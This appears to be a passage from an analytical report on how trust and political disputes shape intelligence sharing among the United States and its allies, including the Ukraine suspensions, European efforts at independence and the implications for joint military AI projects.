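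These cases suggest that trust affects how much governments share more than whether they share at all. An intelligence service that is wary of a partner will probably still warn it about a bomb on a passenger train. It is less likely to hand over years of raw intercepts to train an AI model, because it could not easily see how the partner used them or get them back. Joint AI projects may therefore need more trust, or much better auditing, than exchanging finished reports does.

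### Limits on what an ally may do

Allies can limit one kind of intelligence without leaving a partnership. In autumn 2025, American forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and Pacific that the Trump administration said belonged to drug traffickers. Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence that could help with the strikes because it considered them illegal. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) adds that Canada and Colombia may have stopped or changed their sharing too.

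Accounts of the British decision differ. Washington Monthly described a complete suspension of intelligence sharing in the Caribbean, while Just Security described a limit only on intelligence about suspected drug vessels. The narrower account fits the legal concern better, since a report on smuggling in a port might not help anyone attack a boat. Britain has not publicly suggested that it stopped sharing other maritime intelligence with the United States.

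The episode is weaker evidence of lost trust than it first appears. Three legal scholars had warned that an ally could break international law by supplying intelligence that made the strikes easier. Britain might therefore have imposed the same limit even if it completely trusted what the Americans told it about the strikes.

The Dutch case is closer to a direct statement of distrust. In October 2025, the head of Dutch military intelligence publicly expressed concern that the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights. De Mitri, in a commentary on European intelligence, reports that the Dutch services also scaled back what they shared. Orden, in *Rethinking European intelligence cooperation*, sees a wider strain on the priorities Europe and the United States share and on the professional standards their services once took for granted.

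Outsiders cannot tell from the Dutch officials' remarks which reports the services withheld or whether American analysts noticed. The officials may also have wanted to send Washington a message, or to assure Dutch citizens that someone was checking. But intelligence chiefs rarely criticise their most powerful partner in public, so the remarks probably reflected real concern.

### Cutoffs and the search for independence

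New Zealand's experience suggests that a long cutoff need not drive an ally out of a partnership. In February 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back intelligence sharing and military exercises, and in 1986 it suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand. New Zealand kept its policy but stayed in the Five Eyes, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai that also served its partners.

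New Zealand therefore gained a new capability while remaining part of the same network, and it was far from any war. Ukraine had much less time to adjust in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky. According to de Mitri, the aim was to push Zelensky into diplomatic talks. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, the day Ukraine agreed to a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

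The suspension seems to have worked quickly as pressure on Ukraine, but it also alarmed governments that were not its target. In RUSI's *Intelligence sharing and NATO*, Neil Melvin, a researcher at the think tank, calls the suspension a "flashing amber light" for America's intelligence partners. He saw new caution in the relationship but not yet a crisis. By June, European security officials told Stars and Stripes that their fear of an abrupt cutoff had subsided. They were trying to keep receiving American intelligence while finding ways to rely on it less.

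The threat returned in October 2026. Washington warned that it might suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped its long-range strikes on Russian energy sites, according to a CNN report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). The threat also covered American weapons that European countries buy for Ukraine. At first there was no indication that Washington was carrying out the threat, according to a Politico report cited in the same outlet's *No sign U.S. is cutting off weapons or intelligence to Ukraine* (2026).

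Accounts of the next few days conflict. On 14 October, Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* reported that Zelensky had received no advance warning from partners before a new wave of Russian attacks, while Trump said that sharing continued. Ukrainian officials said that day that some key intelligence appeared to have stopped, according to Livingstone's (2026) *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*. In an interview broadcast on 18 October, Zelensky said the United States had interrupted the sharing and then resumed it.

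Both leaders could have been partly right. The United States may have kept sending other intelligence while withholding the missile warnings. Trump may also not have known about a decision made by lower-level officials, or Zelensky may have mistaken a technical or bureaucratic failure for a deliberate block. But Ukraine's account is specific, and Zelensky later thanked Washington for removing the block, so some interruption probably occurred.

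Nineteen months after the first suspension, Ukraine still had no replacement for the American intelligence that its civilians needed most urgently. According to the Ukrainian news report *Зеленський заявив, що США відновили обмін розвідданими з Україною* (h.ua, 2026), Zelensky said that dozens of countries cooperate with Ukraine on intelligence, but only the United States supplies information on Russian ballistic missile launches. These missiles arrive within minutes, so a late warning is of little use.

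European governments face a slower version of the same problem. Gerhard Conrad, a former senior German intelligence official, told Stars and Stripes that European countries could pool resources to cover limited areas but had no chance of matching the United States worldwide. In RUSI's *Trump’s attacks force Europe to speed up post-America defense plans* (2025), Lungescu says Europe would struggle to fill gaps such as intelligence within a year or two. A cutoff can quickly make an ally want independence, but acquiring satellites and experienced analysts takes much longer.

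### Sweden, Japan and the European Union

Several governments have begun to build more intelligence capacity of their own. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated from the global* (September 2026) reports that Sweden's parliament recently approved the legal changes needed to create a civilian foreign intelligence agency. The new agency is meant to improve strategic warning, recruit human sources and combine different kinds of intelligence. Swedish policymakers reportedly based its structure on Estonia's.

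The article suggests that the reform reflects both a more dangerous world and less confidence in American intelligence. The danger would be enough to explain it, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and joining NATO in 2024 had given Sweden new responsibilities in the Baltic. Sweden looked to neighbouring Estonia for ideas, but that does not show that it wanted to replace the United States.

Japan is also creating a centralised intelligence body, its first since the Second World War. The country has long had weak laws against spying, and stolen Japanese technology has reportedly reached Russian forces in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council expects the change to make Japan more autonomous, but thinks it could also give the United States new sources of intelligence.

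The European Commission plans a small unit to combine intelligence that EU institutions and member states already hold. Just Security traces the plan to ideas that predate the American suspension and the boat strikes, including a report by the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. American unpredictability has since added to the urgency.

European intelligence services also have to overcome distrust of each other. TVP World's *EU plans spy hub as Trump cuts intelligence aid* describes unease in some capitals about sharing secrets across borders, especially given pro-Russian voices in Hungary. Fakti's *European intelligence services join forces against the Russian threat* (2025), retelling a Politico report, says that services are beginning to overcome this distrust and that American hesitancy is speeding up the process.

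Dependence on the United States can discourage allies from trying to reduce it. In March 2025 Konstantin von Notz, who chaired the German parliament's intelligence oversight committee, suggested a European network called "Euro Eyes". Current and former German intelligence officials urged him to drop the idea, partly because they feared that even mentioning it would anger the Trump administration.

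### How cooperation survives political disputes

*Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, argues that observers exaggerate the harm from political disruption. The United States has unmatched collection and analysis, but it also gains a great deal from its partners, so both sides have an interest in continuing to share intelligence.

Daily cooperation in the Five Eyes has survived unusually direct threats. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened to remove Canada from the partnership during a dispute over tariffs. In 2026 a leaked Pentagon memo suggested withdrawing US support for British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands because Britain had shown little enthusiasm for the attack on Iran. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, who describe these threats, warn that continued disruption would probably erode trust.

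American intelligence leaders have tried to protect these relationships. In October 2025 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly visited Brussels quietly and met NATO and EU officials. Several European officials understood the visit as a request to distinguish the steady intelligence services from the volatile White House. Just Security says such reassurance would have been unnecessary a decade earlier.

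It also identifies three assumptions allies have to make when they share intelligence: that they broadly agree on the main threats, that their laws and targeting practices are compatible, and that each side's internal controls work. Good relations between officers can help with all three, but only up to a point. A British analyst may trust an American colleague personally and still be unable to send a report that could lead to an unlawful strike.

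Political leaders can also damage the services that officers have to work with. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the NSA's director, and a month later two senior analysts lost their posts after producing an assessment that contradicted the administration. European officials told Stars and Stripes they worried that warnings could stop even without an order to cut cooperation, because the Americans who used to send them might be distracted or gone.

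Earlier predictions were often less gloomy. In January 2025 a European intelligence official said there was "no reason to think we can't trust them because of who is in power", according to an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News, *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives*. The official was right that many working relationships would survive. But Ukraine lost access to US intelligence within two months, which shows how little those relationships help when leaders decide to stop sharing.

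### Effects on joint military AI

There is much less evidence about joint AI projects. The March 2026 Atlantic Council article says that allies could look for alternatives to American data platforms if they fear unlawful use of their intelligence. This prediction is sensible, but the article gives no example of an ally doing so. The accounts of the Ukrainian, Caribbean and Dutch cases also don't name any military AI project that an ally cancelled as a result.

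NATO still completed its purchase of Maven, an American system, two weeks after the United States ended its first suspension of intelligence to Ukraine. The shock of the suspension was not enough to stop the purchase, but members may have been concerned, because NATO had started the process months earlier.

Governments have several reasons to develop national AI systems, so it is hard to link these moves to intelligence disputes. Britain is investing in its own AI companies and hardware, but the American order that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 gave it a more direct reason to do so than intelligence disputes did. Governments also want the jobs and tax revenue that a successful AI industry could bring. A defence minister who talks about sovereignty may have all these reasons in mind.

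The clearest warning for military buyers came in October 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry said SpaceX had restricted its military Starshield communications terminals unilaterally and without notice, while civilian Starlink terminals continued to work. Zelensky said Ukraine believed the company had acted after a message from the US government. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, confirmed that Starshield was unavailable to Ukraine and said the matter was under discussion.

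Whoever made the decision, Ukraine lost a commercial military service at about the same time as its missile warnings. On 18 October Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving intelligence again, but Starshield was still restricted. An ally could face the same problem with AI if its units reach a cloud model through a supplier's network. Even if the American government resumed sharing data, the software that processed it might remain unavailable.

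The lack of visible cancellations may be partly due to slow procurement. A ministry that loses confidence in a supplier may have two years left on a contract and no good alternative. It would probably start with smaller steps that outsiders would have trouble seeing, such as keeping a copy of its data at home, leaving its most sensitive images out of a shared training set, or testing a second model.

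### Why causes are hard to establish

Because intelligence sharing is secret, it is hard to see what allies share or how they react to it. Suppose an intelligence service sends an ally 1,000 reports a month. After a dispute, it withholds the 20 most valuable and sends 20 routine ones instead. The total stays the same, and officials on both sides can truthfully say that cooperation continues. The ally may notice only when it doesn't receive a warning it would once have been sent.

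Missing intelligence can also have an innocent or internal explanation. Reuters found that sharing had slowed inside the US government, so an ally that didn't receive a report might blame a political decision when American agencies had failed to pass the report to one another. During the October pause, even the Ukrainian and American presidents disagreed in public about whether anything had stopped.

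The seven cases are also a small and unusual group, known because someone announced them, leaked them or complained. Disputes that officials settled quietly within a day are missing, as are most successful exchanges. Ukraine is an especially uncertain guide to how treaty allies would react, since the United States has no obligation to defend it. KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* reports that the US Treasury secretary did not answer directly when an interviewer repeatedly asked whether Washington regarded Ukraine as an ally.

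During 2025 and early 2026, European governments were also dealing with American tariffs, threats to take Greenland, and a peace plan for Ukraine that Washington had drafted largely without them. *No Longer Ironclad* (Bergmann, 2026) argues that Europeans had come to doubt American security guarantees in general. These worries might have led European governments to invest in their own intelligence even if the United States had never suspended anything.

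RBC-Ukraine's *European spies hesitate to share secrets with US due to Trump* relays a Politico report from February 2025 that European agencies were already looking for ways to protect their secrets. This was before the first suspension, which may have made them more cautious but cannot have started their caution.

Much of the remaining evidence is commentary or comes from people with something to gain. Intelligence chiefs who want larger budgets have reason to stress their dependence on Washington, while American officials have reason to call allies' worries unfounded. Interviews with both groups are useful for learning what they fear but are a poor way to measure how much intelligence they share with each other.

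Researchers have also not explored how trust among intelligence agencies relates to public trust in those agencies, according to *Unpacking Trust in International Intelligence Cooperation* (2024), a study of Denmark and Sweden. The link could matter a great deal, because close cooperation between two services can make voters and a third ally lose confidence in them. Denmark's military intelligence service, for example, once helped the NSA spy on Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, and other European leaders.

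### Rivals and excluded partners

Sharing that reassures allies can worry governments outside the group. China often describes the Five Eyes as a bloc meant to contain it. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel think this has some basis, because members do discuss China as a major threat, but they stress that the members disagree about how to deal with it. Around 2021, New Zealand's government resisted what it called the "Five Eyes-ization" of its policy towards China.

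AUKUS has caused similar concern among countries that are not rivals of its members. Washington Monthly notes that Australia has to reassure neighbours worried about militarisation. When the three governments announced the partnership in September 2021, France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra because Australia had secretly negotiated a submarine deal to replace a French contract. Much of France's anger was about losing the contract, but the secrecy added to it.

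Partners who feel excluded may form their own groups. The United States and Israel allegedly failed to notify Gulf states in the opening days of their 2026 war with Iran. The Atlantic Council's September article reports that doubts about American reliability have since encouraged closer cooperation among the Gulf states, including on intelligence. This cooperation may make them safer, but the United States could learn less from them.

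Rival states also share intelligence and technology with each other. Russia has reportedly given Iran intelligence for targeting American facilities, and China has exported dual-use technology to Russia in return for military intelligence and training. Western cooperation may have encouraged some of this sharing, but these governments also have their own wars and ambitions, so they might not stop if the Five Eyes shared less.

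Disclosure can alarm a rival instead of calming it. When AUKUS announced that AI would process data from its submarine-hunting sonobuoys, the three members showed each other that the project was making progress. A Chinese naval officer could read the announcement as a warning that Chinese submarines would become easier to find. Even a completely honest announcement can give China a reason to build quieter submarines or look for ways to deceive the software.
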